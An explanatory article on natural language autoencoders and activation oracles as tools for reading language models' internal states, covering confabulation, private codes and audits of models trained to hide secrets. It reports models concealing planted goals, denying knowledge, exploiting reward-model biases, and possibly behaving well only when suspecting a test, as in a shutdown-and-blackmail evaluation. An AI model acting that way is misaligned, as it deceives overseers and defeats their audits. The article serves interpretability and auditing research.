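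The researchers chose which cases to publish, so readers can't tell from them how often a description leads to a useful finding. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises looking for themes in the descriptions, which can contain false details, and confirming any finding by another method.

### Asking a question or reading a description

An auditor who wants to know whether a model represents its user as Russian can ask an oracle directly. The trouble is that the question suggests an answer. An NLA receives no question, so if "Russian" turns up in its description, the auditor didn't put it there. Suppose the two methods behave as follows:

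| Result | If the model represents the user as Russian | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle answers yes | 90% | 30% |
| The description mentions Russian | 40% | 1% |

The oracle is three times as likely to answer yes when the claim is true as when it is false, while the description is 40 times as likely to mention Russian. But the oracle answers no in 10% of the true cases and 70% of the false ones, so a no is fairly strong evidence against the claim. The description fails to mention Russian in 60% of the true cases and 99% of the false ones, so the lack of a mention is very weak evidence. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an auditor might use an NLA to form a suspicion and an oracle to follow it up.

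Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answered "no" regardless of the question. On a test for flattery, one oracle was right half the time, which is no better than chance. But it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct than when "no" was. When scored on how well these probabilities ranked the cases, it got 0.83, where chance is 0.5.

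An auditor can't choose which facts an NLA's description includes, and training doesn't favour the ones the auditor cares about. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B at different points in training. In one test, the model had to answer a maths problem immediately, and the description counted as a success if it named a plausible method, such as working with remainders. In another, the description had to contain clues to when a passage from an old book was written. Scores on both tests improved during the first 100 training steps and then declined, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may replace such facts with others that improve the reconstruction more.

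A standard NLA also reads only one layer, so it can miss information that is clearer at another depth. Bazzani and Mossing gave activations from 28 layers to the verbalizer, along with a summary of earlier positions, and briefly rewarded it at the end of training for making true claims. These changes improved most of their scores but didn't clearly help with guessing a blogger's age or telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The activations may contain little information about either.

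Both methods are slow compared with a probe, which needs only one multiplication for each number in the activation. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. In practice, an auditor has to choose which positions to read and may choose the wrong ones.

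Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also combined the two methods by training verbalizers further on the LatentQA questions, which turned them into oracles. These did better than an oracle trained on the questions alone. But training a model first to predict the preceding words, instead of as a verbalizer, often worked about as well and took less compute. Bauer and colleagues still expect NLA training to become the better preparation eventually.

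Like a powerful probe, an oracle can infer something that the target model never did. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* gives the example of a target model whose activations contain several clues that its user is Irish, though the model hasn't inferred this. An oracle could combine the clues itself and wrongly report that the model thinks the user is Irish. A verbalizer isn't asked a question, but it could make the same inference.

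### Chalnev's version

Chalnev had the same idea independently and described it in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*. The paper uses a decoder and an encoder for Qwen3-8B that do the jobs of the verbalizer and the reconstructor. They also had a warm start, followed by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Chalnev's conclusion was more cautious: the descriptions were often plausible but were mostly guesses about the surrounding text.

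In one example, Alice gives some apples to Bob. The decoder described a woman called Sarah giving away marbles, which matches the structure of the event but not its details.

Descriptions like this can still identify the activation they came from. When Chalnev encoded each description and looked for the closest match among 1,000 activations, the match was the original 95.7% of the time. As with the story about Sarah, a description can have the wrong woman and the wrong objects and still pick out the right text if only one of the 1,000 involves a woman handing over counted objects. Chalnev takes the result mainly as a sign that the round trip from activation to description and back works. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites it as the earliest evidence that this kind of training can produce text that identifies activations without describing them.

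Differences in scale and design probably explain some of the gap between these results and Anthropic's. Chalnev's descriptions had at most 128 tokens, and the reconstructions had a *cosine similarity* of about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 means the two activations point in the same direction. For activations of length one, the squared distance is 2 × (1 − cosine), a form of the loss that also appears in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). A cosine of 0.8 therefore gives an error of 0.4. The average squared distance from the mean can't be more than 1 for such activations, so the FVE would be 0.6 at best, the bottom of Anthropic's range. Chalnev's warm start also included training on predicting nearby words, which may have led the decoder to keep guessing at the text.

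Chalnev also compared the descriptions with probes, and the probes did better on all six classification tasks. A probe on the last activation correctly classified whether a film review was positive 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for another language model that read the description. The gap was wider in arithmetic. Chalnev took activations from just before the answer to problems such as 4 × 7. When the answer had two digits, a probe identified the first digit every time, but none of the 50 descriptions gave the correct number.

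## Whether the translations are true

An NLA's developers judge it mainly by how well the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from the verbalizer's description. This suggests an argument for believing the descriptions:

1. The reconstructor learns about the activation only from the description.
2. It rebuilds the activation closely.
3. So the description contains enough information to pick out that activation.
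4. So the description is true of the activation.

The first three steps are reasonable, but the fourth doesn't follow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they point out that nothing in their training objective requires the text to be related in meaning to the activation. A description that rebuilds an activation well might still usually be true, and several groups have tested this.

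### How a false sentence can work

In the toy model, the first number of an activation favours "cat" and the second favours "dog". Suppose the model reads "The cats chased the dog" and has the activation (2, 1). A very simple reconstructor adds (2, 0) for "cats", (0, 1) for "dog" and (1, 1) for "animals", and ignores all other words.

| Description | True? | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
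| The cats chased the dog | yes | (2, 1) | 0 |
| The dog chased the cats | no | (2, 1) | 0 |
| Some animals were running | yes | (1, 1) | 1 |

The second description is false, but it gets a perfect score, higher than the third, which is true but vague. Like Chalnev's story about Sarah and the marbles, it could also be used to pick out the right activation from a large collection. The mistake doesn't lower the score because this reconstructor's output doesn't depend on who did the chasing.

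Training could make a false word useful. If the reconstructor learned to add (0, 1) for "mouse", then "The cats chased the mouse" would also score perfectly, although "mouse" would stand for a dog only in this verbalizer and reconstructor.

### How often the details are wrong

A *confabulation* is a fluent claim that is false about the thing being described. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for confabulations by running their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and having Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim against that text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's theme were accurate more often than names and quotations, and most of the false claims were related to the text's subject.

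When the team ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations are similar, so a mistake could also recur.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the text concerned somebody's real name, but it gave three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

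Those percentages probably overstate how often the descriptions misrepresent the activation. For example, if a model is planning to end a line with "rabbit", a description that mentions the plan can be correct even though the text so far doesn't support it. This explanation doesn't apply to the singer's name.

Descriptions with so many unsupported claims can still be informative. Lek and colleagues gave the descriptions to another language model, which hadn't seen the original texts, and asked it about properties such as topic, sentiment and tense. It answered 79% to 86% of the questions correctly. They also used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked who lent the book. Within a few hundred steps of training the team's own NLAs, the correct answer was on average about 3 to 11 times as probable given the right description as given the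 description of the paired text. Some of that gap may come from the paired description misleading the reader, but the descriptions clearly contained more information than the topic alone.

Neither of two studies found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more accurate. In the study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued, even though deleting a single true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. That trend was noisy. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, confabulation increased as the reconstructions improved. The two teams used different models and judges, so their results may not conflict.

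The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* summarises. They trained one NLA with a normal warm start and another with a warm start full of implausible claims. The two explained nearly the same fraction of variance, 0.70 and 0.68, so their reconstruction scores gave almost no reason to prefer the first. But a language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's.

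### Whose knowledge a description contains

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so a correct answer may come from that knowledge rather than from the activation. Before NLAs existed, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* using Patchscopes and verbalizers trained on the LatentQA questions.

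The first tests, such as naming a country's currency from a model's activations, came from earlier research. For comparison, an ordinary model received the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64% | 68% |
| Trained verbalizer | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

A verbalizer could therefore do well on these tests by recovering the text from the activations and answering the question itself, so a good score wouldn't show that it had read anything the target model added.

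To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers trained target models on facts about invented people. In one version, a reader could guess some facts, such as country of origin, from a person's name. The trained verbalizer had never learned about these people, but it named the right country 72% of the time. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the facts so that names no longer helped, and most scores fell close to zero. The verbalizers' answers matched the unshuffled facts better than the ones the target model had learned. In a third version, with invented attributes as well as invented people, every score was zero.

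The missing facts were in the activations. On a larger set of made-up people, a simple probe chose the right attribute 25% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, while a verbalizer trained on the same kind of facts still scored zero. The probe had an easier task, since it only had to choose from a short list, but its result shows that the verbalizer didn't fail because the information was absent. The activation oracles described above have since reached about 14% on a similar test, so verbalizers don't always fail at this.

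An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so both begin with the same knowledge. This removes the mismatch between them but makes it harder to detect details that the verbalizer adds from its own knowledge. If a text mentions a dynasty and the description names one of its kings, the target model may have been representing that king, or the verbalizer may have added the name itself.

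### Which claims the reconstruction depends on

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much individual claims contribute to the score, using Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. The descriptions averaged 0.84 on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than a match with the wrong activation.

Dingeto then replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative, leaving the rest of the description unchanged. Only 2.1% of these changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The share was 1.6% with a cut-off of 0.10 and 4.2% with a cut-off of 0.02.

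The 2% is a lower bound on the share of claims that reflect something in the activation, and the other 98% were not necessarily false. The test counts a claim only if the reconstructor reacts strongly enough to the change, and it often doesn't react to information that is there. In a check with topics known to be in the activation, the reconstruction score recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims at the same rate, the real figure would be about 7.5%. This correction is rough, since the reconstructor may be even less sensitive to details than to topics, but it suggests that the share is small, though larger than 2%.

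Most of the score came from the general subject. Paraphrased descriptions kept 89% of the score, while descriptions with their content words masked kept only 4%. Many specific facts may not have been in the activation. After correcting for chance, probes recovered such facts about 6% of the time, compared with 18% for the gist. A verbalizer that has learned to write confident, detailed summaries can invent the missing details with little effect on its score.

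True text can also score badly. When Dingeto gave the reconstructor the opening of the original text instead of a description, it scored only 0.27. This is partly because the reconstructor was trained on descriptions, but Dingeto doesn't think that explains most of the low score.

### Private codes

The toy reconstructor that learned to treat "mouse" as a dog was using a private code. Dingeto found codes like this in small models trained on stories that followed a template. Each story introduced a person, a place and an object, then described what the person did and found. Dingeto knew every detail, so could judge which claims were true without using a language model.

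In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA read the activation before the story revealed what she did next. Its description had her at a market with a mirror, about to paint, and it scored 0.94. Changing each word showed which ones the reconstructor was using:

| Word in the description | True? | Fall in the score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | yes | 0.01 |
| market | no | 0.10 |
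| mirror | no | 0.11 |
| paint | no | 0.14 |

The reconstructor relied on three false words and barely used the true one. Similar codes appeared in all five runs with standard training, although nothing had rewarded the models for hiding information. Training had produced wording that worked between the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

Dingeto checked this by giving the descriptions to a second, separately trained reconstructor. In the parts of the descriptions that carried codes, the first reconstructor had depended on 53% to 89% of the claims, while the second depended on only 8% to 23%. The second reconstructor still used the true claims, so the difference wasn't just because it was worse at reconstruction. This is a better test than paraphrasing, because a code based on topics can survive paraphrasing.

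Nobody has clearly shown such codes in an NLA for a full-sized model. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. The typical rewording moved the rebuilt activation 2.1% as far as substituting a description of a different conversation would have. But about one rewording in 20 moved it more than 25% as far, and reading the texts didn't reveal which ones would. Most of the NLA's language therefore seems to be ordinary English, with a few unexplained exceptions.

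### Identifying and discriminating

A description *identifies* an activation if it picks that activation out from others. It *discriminates* if it also lets a reader tell a true account of that activation from a false one. Denamganaï tested the same NLA for both abilities.

The first test compared the NLA's description of each of 40 conversations with eight descriptions of other conversations. The reconstructor turned every description into an activation. In all 320 comparisons, the activation from the original description was closer to the real one.

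For the second test, another language model changed one claim in each description. In one case, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a user asking about trademark compliance. The original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the NLA may have done no better than chance.

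Some geometry explains why one claim matters so little. The rebuilt activation already points about 22 degrees away from the real one. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at a right angle to the existing error. For angles this small, Pythagoras' theorem is a good approximation:

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06

The false claim adds only about 0.06 degrees to the error. Even a light paraphrase that keeps every claim true adds 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much, and a description of a different conversation adds almost 24 degrees.

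The test gave the NLA an advantage by using the reconstructor that had trained with the verbalizer and by comparing candidates with the real activation, which a person reading a description wouldn't have.

Another assumption probably made the result look worse than it should. Denamganaï treated the NLA's own description as true and a rival as false if the rival's new content didn't appear in the conversation. But Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from a released NLA for the same model lacked support in the text. If a description wrongly mentions trademarks, changing the word to "copyright" replaces one false claim with another, so the comparison has no right answer. Such comparisons pull the average towards 50%. The 60.2% is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, though the geometry still shows how little a single claim affects the score.

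All these claims were also about the conversation, so anyone could have checked them by reading it. Denamganaï didn't test claims about what the model was planning or trying to do.

### The philosophical argument

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction couldn't establish such claims even if every detail about the text were right. Their argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A description can *identify* an activation, by giving enough information to locate it, or *characterise* it, by stating what it does in the model's computation.
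2. The reconstructor only needs to locate the activation.
3. So the score rewards a characterisation for moving the rebuilt activation closer to the original, whether or not the characterisation is true.
4. An explanation is faithful only if the activation really plays the role that the explanation gives it.
5. So a high score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

One example is a description of a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half of the description may be enough to locate the state. If somebody replaced the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the activation rebuilt from it.

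An intervention could distinguish these two characterisations. In earlier work at Anthropic, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced an internal pattern for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the pattern hadn't played the role they attributed to it, the answer probably wouldn't have changed to Sacramento.

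One objection is that characterisations do affect the reconstruction. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description moved the rebuilt activation enough to change whether Opus 4.6 chose odd or even numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that the evidence came from the model's behaviour, and that a false phrase that produced the same reconstruction would have scored just as high. They seem to be right. The score could still be weak evidence of truth if true characterisations usually led to better reconstructions than false ones, but nobody has measured whether they do. In their experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the text.

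A more practical reply is that NLAs are for generating hypotheses, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise checking by other methods. An unreliable source can be very useful if its suggestions are easy to check and some are right. Šekrst and Geld answer that this advice works least well for the tasks auditors most want NLAs for, which are finding hidden goals, deception and unspoken suspicions of being tested. In a commercial model, auditors have no independent record of any of these to check against.

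The hypotheses can still be tested, despite this serious limit. The descriptions led researchers to the faulty training data that had made Opus 4.6 reply in Russian, which nobody had been able to explain. A claim about a hidden goal may likewise predict what the training data contains or how the model will behave in a new situation. Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest a general check, in which researchers edit the characterisation, turn both versions into activations, add the difference to the model and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. As with the odd and even numbers, this can show that a state affects a choice, but not that the state is a belief.

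They also recommend that developers publish the confabulation rate for claims that can be checked, and treat it as the lowest plausible rate for claims that can't. Publishing the rate is sensible. But claims about a model's processing could be wrong more or less often than claims about its text, because being harder to check doesn't make a claim more likely to be false.

### Rewarding more than one guess

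Some simple repairs have failed. Dingeto tried rewarding a verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depends on. The verbalizer's score rose because it restructured its sentences, but a separate check of individual claims found no improvement. Generating five descriptions and having a judge choose the most accurate one only lowered the rate of false claims from 74.7% to 68.8%, because few of the five were much better than the others.

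Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task. A standard reconstructor makes a single guess, so some true information doesn't reduce its expected error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description correctly says that it is horizontal. This rules out two of the four possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0). Guesses must have length one, and any such guess has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the description.

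Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, which the reconstructor must remove. Suppose the real activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.6). The nearest of the four possibilities is (0, 1), which is wrong. If the description includes the word "horizontal", the reconstructor can rule that out and choose (1, 0). The word now improves the result, so the verbalizer is rewarded for using it. The actual method does this at many noise levels and uses the errors to estimate how probable the activation is, given the description.

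| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Questions answered, standard NLA | Questions answered, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions contained fewer unsupported claims for all three models and remained about as useful for answering questions about the text. They also had roughly 35% to 50% fewer writing faults. But well over half of the claims were still unsupported. Much of the gain came from keeping confabulation from increasing after the warm start, and the new reward still increases when a false claim makes the activation easier to recover. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may have contributed. They measured whether the text supported the claims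 but didn't test whether the descriptions correctly explained the models' processing.

### Training against false rivals

Denamganaï proposes a more direct change: showing the NLA true and false accounts of the same activation during training and rewarding it for separating them. Nobody has yet reported trying this. The nearest evidence comes from a small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output, which separated original descriptions from altered ones 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the usual score. But the alterations were meant to change the wording and keep the meaning, so the classifier may have learned to recognise rewriting. Denamganaï hasn't yet tested the classifier on the rival descriptions that contain false claims.

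Finding suitable rival claims is harder. A researcher can make a false claim about a conversation by changing "trademark" to "copyright", but to make a false claim about a model's plans, they would already have to know the plans. Finding those out is the problem known as *eliciting latent knowledge*. Training on false claims about conversations might make an NLA better at describing conversations but no better at describing plans. Denamganaï suggests causing the internal state on purpose, for example by steering the model, so that researchers know the right account.

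### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's repair, called RECAP, changes the target model instead of the NLA. During the target model's training, RECAP uses simple classifiers to read chosen facts from the activations and adjusts the model's weights to make those facts easier to read. Dingeto then discards the classifiers and tests the result with new probes and a new NLA, so the model can't pass by encoding the facts in a way that only the original classifiers can read.

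This worked almost perfectly on the template stories. New probes recovered every chosen fact correctly, and the output of new verbalizers was correct about those facts nearly every time. For the story about Mia, the description now included the forest and the compass. None of the five runs produced private codes. The verbalizer's output still included an invented ending, which the model hadn't processed yet, but the reconstruction didn't depend on it.

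The results were less complete on Pythia 160M, a small language model that had already been trained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 words to keep readable. When a new verbalizer named one of these words, it was right about 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. A probe used to check the verbalizer's claims ranked a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. The training raised the model's perplexity by about 1%, which was within the noise.

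The probe also worked on false claims chosen to be hard to detect. Dingeto replaced true words in descriptions with false ones, choosing the replacements that lowered the reconstruction score least. These lowered it about 87% less than random false words did, so the score was nearly useless for catching them. The probe still ranked true claims above these false ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but did no better than chance without it.

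RECAP gave the probe an advantage only for the words Dingeto had chosen, and this advantage faded quickly. After 250 steps of ordinary training without the classifiers, a new probe's accuracy at identifying those words fell from 99% to 32%. Bringing the classifiers back for every tenth step preserved most of the effect, but a developer would have to keep doing this throughout training.

RECAP also loses much of the appeal of an NLA, which is that it can reveal something nobody thought to ask about. RECAP protects only facts that somebody chose in advance, and once those facts are easy to read, a probe is more accurate than the verbalizer and uses much less compute.

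A fact can also be readable without the model using it. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed. A developer could therefore make a fact about a model's goals easy to read while the model acted on something stored elsewhere.

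## Tests where the hidden fact is known or controlled

Descriptions of an ordinary model's plans are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of those plans. Researchers can get around this by teaching a model a secret, then seeing whether somebody who doesn't know the secret can find it. If they can't create or observe the hidden fact, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested, they can change the conditions that should affect it and see whether the readings change too. Activation oracles and NLAs have had some success on both kinds of test, but much less with behaviour that nobody planted.

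### Planting a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never writes the word.
- One gives advice that fits the user's gender while denying that it knows the gender.
- One follows an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as ordinary characters, but won't reveal what the instruction was.

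The team first checked that each model had learned its secret, because the test would be meaningless otherwise. For example, when they asked the word-game model for hints about any word, it kept giving hints about the secret one.

A smaller language model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret, with or without help from a tool. The auditor can sometimes guess the word from the hints alone, so a tool has to beat the score the auditor gets from reading the conversation. The team also ran the tools on the original model, which had not learned the secret. Those readings didn't help the auditor, so the useful clues had come from the secret-keeping model and not from the tool or the question. The exception was the Base64 instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

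The most important comparison is with an auditor who questions the model cleverly without looking inside it. The auditor can write the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message, since it learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. Such techniques uncovered the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped with those two secrets, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and then its activations may not contain the secret.

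How a secret is planted can also make a tool look better than it is. In an earlier version of the experiment, the word-game model trained only on material about its secret, and methods that read activations did unrealistically well. After the team mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, nearly every method struggled when the auditor asked for the word directly.

### Oracles and the secret word

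Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on the same three kinds of secret. They recorded a model's activations while it answered without revealing its secret, then asked the oracle a single question. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any model with a secret. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. For the encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle also did better than the best questioning trick on two of the three kinds of secret.

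A score of 21% is far above chance when the answer could be almost any word. But an auditor would still get a wrong word about four times in five, and the oracle isn't trained to express doubt. Bauer and colleagues reduced this problem by asking ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. In their version of the word game, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. The stricter rule produced an answer in only 19.4% of cases, but 94.3% of those answers were correct.

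The result also depends on which tokens' activations the auditor reads. Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA descriptions mentioned the secret word far more often at the token that opens the model's turn than anywhere else, so averaging activations over a longer stretch made the word harder to find. In another test, a model with a broken tool made up the records it was supposed to look up. The signs of invention were spread across the made-up passage, so averaging helped until the stretch became longer than the passage. An auditor who doesn't know what is hidden won't know whether to read a single token or average over many.

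The word game avoids another difficulty of real audits, where somebody would first have to think of asking whether there is a hidden fact. In the game, the auditor already knows that there is a secret word.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the auditor's task more open-ended in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it. All were also trained not to confess, by one of two methods. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

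| Tool given to the agent besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in many versions | 58.0% |
| User messages for the model to write, in many versions | 53.2% |
| Openings for the model's answers, in many versions | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a helper model to write many different prompts and collect the answers, without examining the internals of the model being tested. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than in ordinary conversation.

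Tools that use the model's internals, including activation oracles, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference for models that had learned from conversations, and they often lowered the success rate when the training against confession was stronger.

Sheshadri and colleagues also noticed that tools didn't always help the agent, even when their output contained good evidence. Sometimes the agent barely used the tool. In other cases it failed to separate the evidence from the noise, or to work out what the evidence meant. A test that checks only whether the answer appears in a tool's output will therefore overestimate how useful the tool is.

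### Auditing a hidden objective

The best-known planted secret is a motive to please *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues introduced a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with this motive in 2025, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of it to test NLAs.

The model acquired this motive in two stages. It first trained on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. For example, they score recipes higher for including chocolate and score responses lower for advising the user to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

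An auditor could notice the chocolate just by asking for recipes. To succeed, the auditor's report had to identify the root cause by showing that the model knew that these biases were a documented feature of reward models. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the original experiment. The agent could talk to the model, and in different runs it also had an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, a search tool for the training data, or some combination of these.

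| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|
| None | The agent could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved |
| Only the first stage, with the invented documents | No benefit, because searching already worked well |
| Both stages | The agent succeeded more often |

The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. It showed a pattern for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. Agents also did better with only the first stage of the data than with all of it. When they had all the data, they tended to assume the problem came from later training and searched there.

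In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to something, then read the NLA's descriptions of the response, which labelled the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. Some descriptions named the Oxford study. The NLA's training text didn't include the invented documents, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about the study. The audit aimed to find out what the model knew, so this doesn't undermine it. But the result is weaker evidence that the model was representing reward models when it added the chocolate, because the verbalizer might have supplied the connection.

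The difference in results between layers is some evidence against that explanation. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network. When the researchers trained NLAs on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned individual biases but never the reward models behind them. Those verbalizers presumably had the same background knowledge, so the difference probably came from the activations. Earlier work had also found patterns for reward-model bias in the middle layers of this network but not in later ones. The model may have already turned the general idea into a decision about what to write before those later layers.

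The researchers relied on earlier work to choose the middle layer, where another team had already found the relevant pattern. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model with a single NLA might pick the later layer, collect a list of odd habits and miss what connects them.

### Measuring a suspicion nobody can observe

Researchers can't look up whether a model believes it is being tested, as they can with a motive they planted themselves. If a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, safety tests would be misleading. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test in the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present. However, the NLA's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed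 scenario designed to manipulate me".

The researchers couldn't check that phrase against the model's actual belief, so they reasoned that if NLA descriptions track the belief, references to being tested should become more common when the model has more reason to suspect a test. For each transcript, they picked 50 random positions in the model's responses, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and had another model grade the descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description showed such signs. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time.

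They first compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. The NLA reading was positive more than 5% of the time on 10 of the 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The reading was also positive for 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the ordinary coding rate extends to about 14%, so evaluations that only just exceeded 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

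Next, the researchers steered the model by adding a direction to its activations. They had computed this direction by comparing a prompt stating that the model was being tested with a similar prompt that didn't state this. Adding the direction raised the NLA reading on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the reading. Because the researchers had added the "this is a test" pattern to the activations, the experiment shows that the NLA can detect such a pattern, but not that a suspicion the model forms by itself looks the same.

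The realism test avoids this problem by changing only the prompts. Claude rewrote questions from 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The NLA reading fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

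Rewriting a prompt also changes the text, however, and an NLA's description might mention an exam because the text looks like one. The researchers designed their grader to ignore descriptions that only mentioned the format of a task, which helps. Another useful check would be to measure how often a separate model, given only the transcript, would classify it as a test. If its answers changed in the same way as the NLA's, the NLA's readings might reflect the prompts more than Opus 4.6.

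An easier method is to ask the model afterwards whether it thought the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because the question could lead the model to put together clues it hadn't connected before, and because a deceptive model might lie.

These percentages depend partly on how many positions the researchers read. Suppose each position in a transcript has a 1% chance of giving a positive description, independently of the others. Reading 50 positions would make the transcript count as aware 39% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39. Reading 200 would raise that to 87% with no change in the model. A reading of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested, or that it believes this in 20% of conversations.

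The readings can also be too low. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested more often than the NLA reading indicated. Fifty positions cover little of a response thousands of tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. The researchers therefore recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions.

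### Vague answers and uneven progress

Oracles have been frustrating to use outside these tests. Earlier testers reported that they gave vague answers and made things up. Bauer and colleagues built a new oracle that did both less often, but it still scored only 0.205 for avoiding vagueness, up from 0.076, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They say that it still frequently invents details, and that in many settings people could learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

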